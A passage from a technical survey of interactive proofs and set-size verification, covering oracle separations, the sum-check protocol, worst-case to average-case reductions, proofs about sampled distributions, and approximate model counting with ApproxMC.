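The argument with hidden members is enough to build such an oracle. Let the oracle answer questions about membership in some set of strings, and consider the claim "this set contains no string of length $n$". The claim is in coNP relative to the oracle, since a single string would refute it. Now go through all polynomial-time verifiers one by one, and for each pick a new length $n$, so large that the verifier can check only a tiny share of the $2^n$ strings:

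1. If no prover can convince this verifier when the set has no string of length $n$, leave the set that way. The claim is true and the verifier doesn't accept it.
2. If some prover can, add one string of length $n$ that the verifier is very unlikely to check. The claim is now false, but the same prover still convinces the verifier.

Either way, the verifier fails on at least one length. If the lengths are far enough apart, later additions don't affect earlier verifiers, so no verifier works for every length.

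In his thesis, Fortnow extended the result to several provers who can't communicate with one another. At the time, such oracles looked like a serious obstacle. Most known proofs in complexity theory relativize, meaning they remain valid when all parties have access to the same oracle. Such a proof could not have shown that coNP has interactive proofs, because it would also have applied to Fortnow and Sipser's oracle.

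### Proofs that use the formula

The obstacle lasted less than two years. In December 1989, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, gave an interactive proof for the exact number of satisfying assignments of a formula. The proof avoids the obstacle by using the formula itself, which a black box hides.

The method turns the formula into a polynomial $p$. "Not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x + y - xy$. If every variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all assignments is the number of satisfying ones. But one can also put in other numbers, such as 17 for $x$, which mean nothing in logic. The two parties calculate modulo a prime $q$ greater than $2^n$ and proceed as follows:

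1. The prover states the number $C$ of satisfying assignments.
2. He leaves the first variable open, sums $p$ over all 0/1 values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial $g(x_1)$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = C$, draws a random number $r_1$ below $q$, and sends it to the prover.
4. They fix $x_1 = r_1$ and treat the next variable in the same way, with $g(r_1)$ in place of $C$. They continue until every variable has a random value.
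5. The verifier computes $p(r_1, \ldots, r_n)$ from the formula and compares it with the last value the prover is committed to.

For "$x$ or $y$", which has three satisfying assignments, an honest prover sends

$$g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) = x + 1.$$

The verifier finds that $g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3$. A prover who claims only one satisfying assignment must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so he has to send a line other than $g$. Two different lines agree at no more than one point. Unless the verifier happens to draw that point, the prover is left with a false claim about the next variable and has to lie again. In the last step, the verifier computes the true value itself.

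If the formula is a list of clauses and no variable appears in more than $d$ of them, each polynomial the prover sends has degree at most $d$. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than $d$ points, so a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most $nd/q$. With 100 variables, each in at most 30 clauses, this bound is below $2^{-88}$.

To prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, the prover claims $C = 0$. The same protocol proves the exact size of any set whose membership check is a known circuit. To turn the circuit into a formula, one adds a variable for each gate's output and clauses that force the variable to equal that output. This doesn't change the number of solutions, since the inputs determine every gate's output.

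The last step needs more than a black-box membership check, because the verifier needs the value of $p$ at a random point and the check gives it only where every variable is 0 or 1. Since the protocol does not treat the membership check as a black box, neither the bound of $N/3K$ checks nor Fortnow and Sipser's oracle result applies to it.

The collapse theorem does not rule out the protocol either, because the number of rounds grows with the number of variables. Selman and Sengupta describe the protocol as taking linearly many rounds. Their theorem makes a polylogarithmic number unlikely, but leaves open the wide range between polylogarithmic and linear.

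The protocol also requires far more computing power from an honest prover. An NP oracle is enough for him in the lower-bound protocol, but here he has to compute exact sums over up to $2^{n-1}$ assignments, which Toda's theorem suggests is much harder.

In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that the result surprised theorists for more than one reason, including the 1988 oracle.

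Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle for this purpose, but a random oracle has the same effect. Goldreich (2003) describes a result he published with six colleagues in 1994, that some coNP claims have no interactive proofs relative to a random oracle. Some theorists had conjectured that whatever holds relative to a random oracle also holds without one, but this result and IP = PSPACE together refute that.

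Oracle results of this kind are still appearing. In 2026, Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which a quantum computer can quickly solve problems that have no interactive proofs (*Open No More*, 2026, on the blog Computational Complexity). Without an oracle this can't happen, because PSPACE contains every problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly. Such results limit what a verifier can learn by running a program as a black box, but not what it can learn by also reading the program.

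### What the 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT changes

A verifier who has the formula could also search for a satisfying assignment without the prover. In 3-SAT, the standard form of the problem, a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Since 1999, researchers have often assumed the exponential time hypothesis of Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, which states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time at least $2^{cn}$.

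In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses of any fixed length, as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, as does the deterministic algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have computer-checked proofs. According to Cook (2026), Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

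These algorithms give shorter proofs that refute a formula. Running one on an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula gives a count of zero, and a record of the run is a proof that needs no prover or coin flips. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula now has such a proof of subexponential length. For the sets built from formulas at the start of this section, the verifier can also find the exact size in subexponential time. This doesn't contradict the bound on membership checks, because the algorithms read the formula.

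OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about $0.97n$. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will beat the clause-learning method that practical solvers use.

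The improvement also doesn't extend to every set with a fast membership check. Rewriting a circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds about one variable per gate. If a circuit has 1,000 inputs and a million gates, the formula has about a million variables, and a time of $2^{0.97 \cdot 1{,}000{,}000}$ is far worse than trying all $2^{1000}$ inputs. Computational Complexity gives the same reason why well-known NP problems such as Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman don't benefit. Speeding up every problem in NP this way would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, which is far below the new bound.

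The collapse theorem concerns proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time, so a subexponential algorithm doesn't affect it. P versus NP was still open in early November 2026. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give every unsatisfiable formula a polynomial-size proof, which is the record of the algorithm's run on that formula. Showing that some unsatisfiable formulas have no polynomial-size proofs would therefore show that P and NP are different. Even if P and NP are different, every unsatisfiable formula might still have a polynomial-size proof, because a short proof can be hard to find.

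## Checking the probabilities of sampled points, 2003 to 2026

A verifier often needs an upper bound on the size of a set but has no secret member of it. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan faced this problem in 2003 when they asked whether cryptography could be based on NP-complete problems. They could not bound the size of a single given set, but they could show that most sets in a large random collection were small, which was enough for their purpose. Later researchers did the same with public coins. Since 2018, others have studied verifiers that can draw samples from a distribution but have no information about how the samples are generated.

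### A prover who plays the oracle

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a code that resists attack only for a few keys is useless. But NP-completeness concerns only the hardest inputs. A reduction could connect the two. This fast randomized algorithm would solve an NP-complete problem $L$ on every input, using an oracle that solves another NP problem $L'$ on most inputs. If $L$ were hard at all, $L'$ would then be hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan studied non-adaptive reductions, which fix all their queries before receiving any answer.

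They showed that such a reduction would give short interactive proofs for coNP. To check that an input is not in $L$, the verifier runs the reduction and the prover answers its oracle queries. The prover can support each yes answer with a witness, since $L'$ is in NP, but can't support a no answer.

Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow had dealt with the simplest case in 1993, where every query is a uniformly random string. Suppose the verifier knows that the right answer is yes for 30 percent of strings. The verifier runs the reduction 100,000 times, with 10 queries per run, and sends all million queries to the prover. About 300,000 should get a yes, with a standard deviation of at most 1,500. The prover can't invent yes answers, and if it hides 6,000 of them, the verifier will almost certainly notice. Fewer than 6,000 lies spoil fewer than 6 percent of the runs, so the verifier can pick a run at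 random and trust its result.

In general, the distribution of the queries depends on the input, and the verifier doesn't know what share of them should get a yes. Bogdanov and Trevisan therefore divide the queries into heavy and light ones. A query of $m$ bits is heavy if the reduction makes it with probability at least $100/2^m$, a hundred times its probability under the uniform distribution. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most one string in a hundred is heavy. A reduction that tolerates an oracle that is wrong on 1 percent of strings still works if the verifier answers no to every heavy query. The light queries are close enough to uniform for a variant of Feigenbaum and Fortnow's method.

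To do this, the verifier has to know which queries are heavy. A query's probability is the share of the reduction's coin sequences that lead to it, so a query is heavy when the set of those sequences is large. The prover can use the lower-bound protocol to show that a query is heavy, but can't show that a given query is light, because the verifier has no secret coin sequence that leads to it.

But the verifier does have such a sequence for any query it generates itself. The first part of Bogdanov and Trevisan's protocol therefore goes as follows:

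1. The verifier privately draws many coin sequences $r_1, \ldots, r_\ell$, runs the reduction on each, and sends the prover the resulting queries $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$.
2. For each $y_j$, the prover states how many coin sequences lead to it.
3. The two parties run the lower-bound protocol on every claim, and the upper-bound protocol with $r_j$ as the secret member.
4. If no test fails, the verifier computes the share of the queries that are light according to the claims.

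The result is an estimate of how often the reduction makes a light query. The prover may have lied about a few of the queries, and the verifier doesn't know which.

### A list instead of a single name

Fortnow's original protocol is too coarse for step 3, and with only one secret member for each set, the verifier can't narrow its gap. Bogdanov and Trevisan let the prover name many candidates instead, in a version of the protocol that they credit to Aiello and Hastad. To test the claim that $S$ has at most $s$ members, with a secret member $r$:

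1. The verifier draws a hash function $h$ with about $s/k$ possible values and sends $h$ and $h(r)$.
2. The prover replies with a list of at most $(1 + \varepsilon/3)k$ members of $S$.
3. The verifier accepts if every string on the list belongs to $S$ and $r$ is one of them.

The hash function must be 3-wise independent, meaning that it maps any three different inputs to independent, uniformly random values, because the proof compares $r$ with two other members at a time. The bounds are

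$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \ge 1 - \frac{9}{\varepsilon^2 k} \quad \text{if } |S| \le s,$$

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{6} + \frac{9}{\varepsilon^2 k} \quad \text{if } |S| \ge (1+\varepsilon)s.$$

If $S$ has $s$ members, about $k$ of them share the hash value of $r$, and the variance of this number is at most $k$. These candidates don't fit on the list if their number exceeds $k$ by more than $\varepsilon k/3$, which by Chebyshev's inequality happens with probability at most $9/(\varepsilon^2 k)$. If $S$ has $(1+\varepsilon)s$ members, there are about $(1+\varepsilon)k$ candidates, so the prover has to leave some out, and $r$ may be one of them.

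For example, let $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $k = 3.6$ million. If the claim is true, there are about 3.6 million candidates, and the prover may list 4.2 million, so he fails at most once in 100,000 attempts. If the set is one and a half times as large as he claims, there are about 5.4 million candidates, and he succeeds about 78 percent of the time. The general bound guarantees only a success rate below 92 percent.

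A single test of this kind is weak evidence, since a liar usually passes. But an honest prover practically never fails, so the verifier can run many tests and reject if even one fails. With 1,000 queries, an honest prover fails at least one test with probability at most 1 percent. A prover who understates 60 set sizes by a factor of 1.5 or more passes all the tests with probability at most $0.917^{60}$, or about half a percent. He can therefore get away with large lies about only a few percent of the queries, and the estimated share of light queries is off by no more than that.

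The prover can still understate many sizes by less than a factor of 1.5. If many queries have probabilities just above the threshold for heaviness, these small lies are enough to make them all appear light. The verifier guards against this by choosing the threshold at random. Out of 1,000 narrow bands of probability that don't overlap, at most 100 can each contain more than 1 percent of the queries, so a random band contains at most 1 percent of them at least 90 percent of the time.

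### Queries hidden among random strings

The verifier also needs the share of queries that are light and have the answer yes. To find this share, it mixes a few queries from the reduction into a long list of uniformly random strings. The prover must give witnesses for the yes answers and show which strings are heavy.

Suppose one string in a thousand comes from the reduction. A light query is less than a hundred times as likely to come from the reduction as from the uniform distribution, so the odds that a light string in the list is one of the hidden queries are at most about 1 to 10. To deny yes answers on the hidden queries, the prover therefore has to deny about ten times as many on the random strings. In a list of 100 million strings, 100,000 come from the reduction, and denying 10,000 of them means also denying about 100,000 random strings. The verifier knows what share of random strings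 should get a yes, and the standard deviation of their number is at most 5,000, so it can detect a shortfall of 100,000.

The verifier can now simulate the reduction much as Feigenbaum and Fortnow did. It runs the reduction many times and checks the number of heavy queries and the number of light queries answered yes against its two estimates. It answers no to every heavy query.

Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that if a non-adaptive reduction exists from an NP-complete problem to solving some NP problem on average, then coNP is contained in NP/poly and the polynomial-time hierarchy collapses to its third level. NP/poly is NP with advice, a fixed extra string for each input length. Here the advice is the share of random strings whose answer is yes. The theorem covers every input distribution that a fast program can generate, as well as reductions to inverting a one-way function. For one-way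 functions, Akavia and colleagues later removed the advice, which brings the collapse down to the second level.

The theorem allows some links between worst-case and average-case hardness, such as the one Miklós Ajtai found in 1996 for lattice problems, where the task is to find short vectors in a regular grid of points. The worst-case problems in such results lie in both NP and coNP, so they are unlikely to be NP-complete. Some of the reductions are also adaptive, and the theorem doesn't cover adaptive reductions.

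### Sampling with size

The verifier has secret coin sequences only for the first round of queries. In an adaptive reduction, later queries depend on earlier answers. Here the prover supplies those answers, so he may be able to work out the later queries or even force particular ones.

*A constant-round public-coin protocol for sampling with size, and applications* (Haitner, Mahmoody-Ghidary and Xiao, 2009) describes a protocol that uses no secrets. Given a function $f$ on a set $S$ of approximately known size, the protocol gives the verifier a random $x$ in $S$ and the approximate number of members of $S$ on which $f$ takes the value $f(x)$.

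The simplest case is a function on the $2^{30}$ strings of 30 bits in which each group of inputs sharing an output has size $g$. The prover can show that $g$ is at least $2^{10}$ by running the lower-bound protocol on one group. The function has $2^{30}/g$ outputs, so he can show that $g$ is at most $2^{10}$ by using the same protocol to show that there are at least $2^{20}$ outputs. Babai and Moran's upper bound on the symmetries of a network used the same trick.

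When the groups have different sizes, the protocol has four steps:

1. The two parties draw many random members of $S$ with public coins.
2. The prover states the size of each member's group and runs the lower-bound protocol to show that the group is at least that large.
3. From these claims the verifier calculates how many outputs $f$ should have, and the prover shows that it has at least that many.
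4. The verifier picks one of the members at random and keeps it along with its claimed group size.

Step 2 stops the prover from overstating group sizes, and step 3 stops him from understating them. But checking the total number of outputs is not enough. Suppose half of the $2^{30}$ strings lie in groups of $2^{10}$ and the other half in groups of $2^{20}$. The first half has 524,288 outputs and the second has 512. If the prover claims that the large groups have only $2^{19}$ members, he implies that the second half has 1,024 outputs instead of 512. The verifier would miss this because it changes the total by only a tenth of a percent.

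Haitner and colleagues therefore have the verifier repeat step 3 for every minimum group size. With a minimum of $2^{19}$, the prover has to show that 1,024 outputs have groups at least that large. Only 512 do, so the verifier easily catches him with the lower-bound protocol. The prover also has to show that each output's group is large enough for the output to count, so one lower-bound protocol runs inside another.

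Haitner and colleagues proved that a prover who passes these tests has stated nearly all the sizes almost correctly. They applied the protocol to commitment schemes, in which a sender fixes a bit without revealing it and can't later open it as the opposite bit. The schemes they considered take a constant number of rounds, and the receiver learns practically nothing about the bit before the sender opens it, however much computing power the receiver has.

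If a reduction used $k$ successive rounds of queries to base the security of such a scheme on NP-hardness, unsatisfiable formulas would have public-coin proofs with about $k$ rounds. For constant $k$, this would collapse the polynomial-time hierarchy to its second level. If $k$ grew more slowly than the number of variables, the proof would need fewer rounds than the one Lund, Fortnow and colleagues found in 1989, and by 2009 nobody had found one with fewer.

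The method doesn't extend to one-way functions in general. If the reduction asks for an input that $f$ maps to $y$, the prover can claim that none exists, and the verifier can't check this.

### Verified histograms and the need for secrecy

The verifier can also use the tests in sampling with size to check a histogram, a table that lists what share of a program's outputs have roughly each probability. Holenstein and Künzler (2013) used such a table in *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* to give a new proof of Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem. The prover sends a histogram of the reduction's queries, and the verifier checks it with public coins and reads off the share of heavy queries. A histogram can pass the check even if many of its probabilities are slightly wrong, so this proof also uses a random threshold.

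They replace the hidden queries by having the verifier send only uniformly random strings. For each string, the prover states the probability that the reduction queries it and runs the lower-bound protocol to show that the probability is at least that high. The prover also gives witnesses for the yes answers, and the verifier checks the number of yes answers against the advice, as before.

Suppose there are no heavy queries. The probabilities of all $2^m$ strings add up to 1, so $2^m$ times the probability of a random string is 1 on average. The verifier computes this average over its sample, using the probabilities the prover claims. The prover can't overstate any probability by much, because he has to prove lower bounds. If he claims half the true probability for strings that account for a fifth of the total probability, the average falls to about 0.9, and the verifier rejects. If there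 are heavy queries, the verifier leaves them out and compares the average for the rest with the share of light queries in the histogram.

Secrecy is therefore unnecessary for this purpose. Holenstein and Künzler point out that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion would already have given a public-coin version of the hidden-query protocol. Their version makes it clearer why the coins can be public. If the total is known and the prover can't overstate any part of it, he can't understate many parts without making the sum too small.

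This argument proves almost nothing about any particular point. Suppose someone names an output of a program with 30 coins and claims that $2^{10}$ coin sequences lead to it, when the true number is $2^{15}$. The error is only about 0.003 percent of all sequences, too small to detect in any total. The public-coin method therefore doesn't supply the missing protocol for a single named output either.

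The public methods also require the verifier to run a program on the prover's coin sequences, but the verifier has no such program when the samples come from an unknown source.

### Samples from an unknown source

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur introduced interactive proofs for unknown distributions in 2018. A distribution $D$ assigns probabilities to $N$ possible values. The prover knows $D$ and claims that it has some property, such as being uniform. The verifier can only draw samples from $D$. It should accept if the claim is true and reject if $D$ is far from every distribution with the property. The distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no values in common.

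Chiesa and Gur's simplest protocol works for any property and takes one message. The prover sends a full description of $D$, and the verifier checks that the description has the property and that samples from $D$ match the description. The verifier needs about $\sqrt N$ samples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors here and in all the figures that follow. For a trillion possible values, that is about a million samples, but the message has to list about a trillion probabilities.

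They also showed that some properties can't be verified with fewer than about $\sqrt N$ samples, no matter how many messages the parties exchange. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, call the proof a simulation argument. If the claim is that $D$ is uniform, the verifier can work out an honest prover's answers itself. Any interactive protocol can therefore be turned into a test that uses the same number of samples but no prover, and such tests need about $\sqrt N$ samples. Proving a set large from samples alone runs into the same difficulty, as the previous section showed.

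A prover helps much more with quantities that are harder to estimate. In *Verifying The Unseen*, Herman and Rothblum (2022) studied properties that don't depend on how the values are labelled, such as the number of values that occur at all, the entropy, and the distance from the uniform distribution. Estimating any of these without help takes on the order of $N/\log N$ samples, or tens of billions for a trillion values. With a prover, the verifier needs only about $\sqrt N$ samples and about $\sqrt N$ bits of communication, in two messages.

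The 2022 protocol contains a proof that a set is small. Suppose the prover claims that $D$ is uniform on $M$ values. The verifier first counts repeats among its samples. If they are as frequent as the claim implies but $D$ is far from uniform on any $M$ values, then the entropy of $D$ must be noticeably higher than $\log_2 M$. The prover therefore has to show that the entropy is no higher than he claims. The verifier draws a list of samples, hashes it with a randomness extractor, and tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover the result or a uniformly random string. The prover can usually tell which he received if the entropy is low, because the likely lists have too few hash values to fill the range. If the entropy is high, the hash values are almost uniform and he can only guess.

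Like Fortnow's related protocol, this one gives the prover the hash value of a secret sample. It is impractical because the honest prover has to search through a number of possible lists that grows faster than any polynomial in $N$.

### Labelling a mixed sample

Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, reduced the honest prover's work to about $N$ steps without increasing the number of samples, bits or messages. The new protocol has no set-size protocol inside. Like Bogdanov and Trevisan, the verifier mixes two kinds of strings so that the prover can't lie about one kind without also lying about the other:

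1. For each position in a list, the verifier tosses a coin and draws either from $D$ or from the uniform distribution on all $N$ values. It sends the list and keeps the coins secret.
2. The prover labels each value with its approximate probability under $D$.
3. For each label, the verifier compares how many values came from $D$ and how many from the uniform distribution.
4. It then draws fresh samples from $D$ and checks that the values with each label turn up again about as often as they should.

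Suppose the prover labels a group of values with the probability $2/N$. Of 1,000 draws from $D$ in this group, half are values whose true probability is $1/N$ and half are values whose true probability is $3/N$. The average over these draws is $2/N$, so the fresh samples do not reveal the false labels. But a value of probability $1/N$ comes up as often in uniform draws as in draws from $D$, and a value of probability $3/N$ comes up a third as often. The group therefore contains about $500 + 167 = 667$ uniform draws, compared with the 500 expected if the label were correct.

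In general, let $P$ be the true probability of a random draw from $D$ that carries the label $p$. Step 4 checks that the average of $P$ is $p$, and step 3 checks that the average of $1/P$ is $1/p$. For any positive random quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}[P] \cdot \mathbb{E}[1/P] \ge 1,$$

with equality only if $P$ is constant. The prover can thus satisfy both tests exactly only by labelling every value correctly. Herman and Rothblum show that if the tests come out approximately right, most of the labels are approximately right too. The verifier handles very likely values, those with probability above about $1/\sqrt N$, without the prover, because they show up often enough in its own samples.

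The verifier's coins must be secret in this test, since a prover who knew which values came from $D$ could label the two kinds differently. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion doesn't help, because it needs a program. Herman's *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (2024) gave a less efficient public-coin protocol with a different test. The verifier sends only uniformly random values, and draws its samples from $D$ after the prover has labelled them. For each label $p$, it checks that the average of $P$ is $p$ and the average of $P^2$ is $p^2$. If both hold, the variance of $P$ is zero, so again every label must be right. For example, if half the values labelled $2/N$ have probability $1/N$ and half have probability $3/N$, the average of $P$ is right, but the average of $P^2$ is $5/N^2$ instead of $4/N^2$.

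To estimate the average square, the verifier counts how often the same value appears in its original list and in two fresh samples. If the list and the samples each have $s$ entries, it can expect about

$$s \cdot \left(\frac{s}{N}\right)^2 = \frac{s^3}{N^2}$$

such triple matches, so $s$ has to be at least about $N^{2/3}$. For a trillion values, that is 100 million samples instead of a million, and about as many bits of communication. The protocol still takes only two messages, and again there is no hashing of sets inside.

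Chiesa and Gur proved that in a public-coin protocol, the number of samples times the number of bits must be at least about the number of samples that a test without a prover needs. For entropy and distance from uniform, this lower bound is nearly $N$. In Herman's protocol the product is about $N^{4/3}$, so a more efficient protocol may exist, but Herman left that question open.

### More properties and other kinds of access

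Properties that depend on the labels need other methods. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties*, by Herman and Rothblum, covers every property that a circuit of limited depth can decide from a full description of the distribution. *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (2024) covers a very broad class of properties with a prover who, like the verifier, has only samples from the distribution. Its guarantee is weaker, because the protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. It assumes hash functions for which nobody can quickly find two inputs with the same output. The protocol uses these functions to hold the prover to what he has already said, not to measure the size of a set.

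*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) gives versions of these proofs for verifiers whose samples are sensitive, so that the exchange reveals little about any single sample. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) considers a prover who claims to have found the best prediction rule of a certain type. The prover sends a description of the data's distribution, and the verifier checks only that a limited class of tests can't distinguish it from the real one. This ensures that every rule of that type has nearly the same error rate under both distributions, so the verifier needs only as many samples as the tests do. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) counts the inputs the verifier draws separately from the function evaluations it makes on them, whereas in Chiesa and Gur's setting the verifier receives each sample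 whole.

### Proving that a distribution is not uniform

All the protocols with unconditional guarantees described so far need at least about $\sqrt N$ samples. In November 2026, Canonne and colleagues showed that a constant number is enough for the opposite claim, that $D$ is far from uniform. Their basic game takes one question and one answer, as in the private-coin test for non-isomorphic graphs:

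1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and sends the prover either a sample from $D$ or a uniformly random value.
2. The prover guesses which it was.

The prover's best strategy is to guess $D$ whenever the value's probability under $D$ is at least $1/N$. If $D$ is at distance $d$ from uniform, he is right with probability $(1+d)/2$, which is 95 percent at a distance of 0.9 and 55 percent at a distance of 0.1. If the verifier plays 20 games and accepts when at least 16 guesses are right, the probability of rejecting at distance 0.9 and the probability of accepting at distance 0.1 are both below 2 percent. This takes at most 20 samples from $D$, regardless of the number of possible values. In each game the verifier sends one value, which is about 40 bits long if there are a trillion possible values.

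Canonne and colleagues argue that this is often the more useful direction, because someone who buys a dataset wants to know that it contains a pattern and isn't just uniform noise. They also give a version in which the buyer learns almost nothing about the data except that the claim is true. The method extends to claims that $D$ is far from every distribution in a given family, provided a few samples are enough to learn a member of the family. In another version, two provers who each know only one of two distributions work together to show that the distributions are far apart. Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum independently studied the same kind of claim for a prover who has too few samples to learn the distribution.

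Together, the results for the two directions show how much it helps to have a program that generates the distribution. For distributions generated by known programs, a standard technique from the theory of statistical zero-knowledge turns claims about entropy into claims about distance. Canonne and colleagues proved that no such efficient reduction exists when only samples are available. Otherwise, a verifier could use it to check that $D$ is uniform with far fewer than $\sqrt N$ samples.

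If $D$ is uniform on a set $S$, its distance from the uniform distribution on all $N$ values is $1 - |S|/N$. The guessing game then proves that $S$ is small compared with $N$, but it can't distinguish the sizes of two sparse sets. For example, if two sets contain $2^{10}$ and $2^{20}$ of the 100-bit strings, both distances are practically 1.

Hashing solves this problem, as it does inside the 2022 protocol. The verifier publishes a hash function with 15 output bits and sends either the hash value of its secret member or a random 15-bit string, and the prover guesses which. The $2^{10}$ members of the small set have at most 1,024 of the 32,768 possible hash values, so the prover can guess right more than 98 percent of the time. With $2^{20}$ members, the hash values are nearly uniform, and he is right at most 55 percent of the time. Fortnow's protocol separates the same two sizes more sharply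 in a single game, with success rates of 97 and 3 percent, but its prover has to name the secret member instead of answering with one bit.

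## Certificates for computer counts of solutions and unsafe inputs, 2013 to 2026

The provers so far have had unlimited computing power. In practice, people count with software that has limited power but can handle many of the formulas engineers care about. Its users are in the verifier's position, because programs have bugs and a wrong count looks just like a right one. Some programs therefore supply a certificate that a second, simpler program can check. A certificate can show that a set has at least a certain number of members by listing that many. To show that the set has no others, it needs a proof that some formula is unsatisfiable, and that proof can take up gigabytes.

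### Halving the solutions until few are left

A satisfiability solver can replace the NP oracle in Stockmeyer's algorithm. This program either finds a satisfying assignment (a solution) or determines that none exists. Solvers need exponential time in the worst case but are fast on many formulas with thousands of variables. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) used one in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* to build ApproxMC, the first program to count the solutions of large formulas in clause form with a guaranteed accuracy.

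The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$. If $S$ is the set of solutions, the output $c$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\frac{|S|}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)|S|\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

ApproxMC uses Carter and Wegman's random table of bits. Each row of the table, together with one bit of the target, amounts to a parity constraint. It picks about half the variables at random and requires the number of true ones among them to be even, or odd, depending on a coin toss. On average, half the solutions satisfy such a constraint. Current versions work as follows:

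1. The solver looks for solutions until it has found a threshold number of them or there are no more. If there are fewer than the threshold, the program outputs the exact count.
2. Otherwise the program draws a list of random parity constraints and finds the smallest $m$ for which the first $m$ constraints leave fewer solutions than the threshold.
3. It counts the remaining solutions and multiplies their number by $2^m$.
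4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh constraints and outputs the median of the results.

The threshold depends only on the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and is usually set to $9.84\,(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon})(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon})^2$, which is about 72 for $\varepsilon = 0.8$. In step 2, adding constraints in a fixed order can only remove solutions, so the program can jump ahead and back between values of $m$ instead of trying every one. The 2013 version drew new constraints for each value of $m$ and needed many more calls to the solver.

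Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the method in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* with a formula of ten variables. It can be read as a problem about dividing five rooms between two people, Ann and Bob, with one variable for each pair of person and room. Each person needs at least one room, and no room is shared. Each room is Ann's, Bob's or empty, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Ann gets nothing in 32 of these, Bob gets nothing in 32, and both get nothing in one, so $243 - 32 - 32 + 1 = 180$ solutions remain.

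Let the threshold be 73, and suppose the program draws these two constraints:

- An even number of these statements are true: Ann has room 1, Ann has room 2, Bob has room 3.
- An even number of these are true: Ann has room 1, Bob has room 1, Ann has room 4, Bob has room 5.

The first constraint leaves 95 solutions, which is still too many. Both together leave 46, so $m = 2$ and the estimate is $4 \cdot 46 = 184$. With other coin tosses, one or both constraints would have required an odd number, leaving 49, 40 or 45 solutions and giving an estimate of 196, 160 or 180.

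With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, any output from 100 to 324 counts as correct for this formula. The analysis of ApproxMC shows that a single round misses this range with probability at most 36 percent. The median of nine rounds can be wrong only if at least five rounds are wrong, which happens with probability at most 19 percent. Nine rounds are therefore enough for $\delta = 0.2$. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

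Chakraborty and colleagues tested ApproxMC with a tolerance of 0.75, an error probability of 0.1 and a limit of 20 hours per formula. It counted the solutions of formulas with up to 33,000 variables. Its answers were within the tolerance on all 95 test formulas that an exact counter finished. The errors added up to 3.3 percent of the sum of the exact counts, although the formulas with the most solutions dominate this measure.

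Later versions are faster. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, replaced very low counts in step 3 with a fixed minimum. This makes underestimates less likely, so the program needs fewer rounds and runs four times as fast on formulas that both versions can handle. Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, gained another factor of 1.65 to 2.46 by searching for the best threshold and minimum instead of using rules of thumb. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) selected better hash functions, which reduced the miss rate of a single round from 1.04 to 0.55 percent in tests on circuit outputs.

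### Certifying an approximate count

ApproxMC's guarantee is a theorem about its algorithm, so it applies to an output only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Tan and colleagues found three faults in the program. The solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints that its developers' random tests could not detect, the random bits were slightly biased, and some random seeds could cause an endless loop. They also found minor flaws in the published analysis. Many other counters have weaker guarantees. Some give only a lower or an upper bound that holds with a stated probability but may be far from the true count, and others give an estimate with no guarantee.

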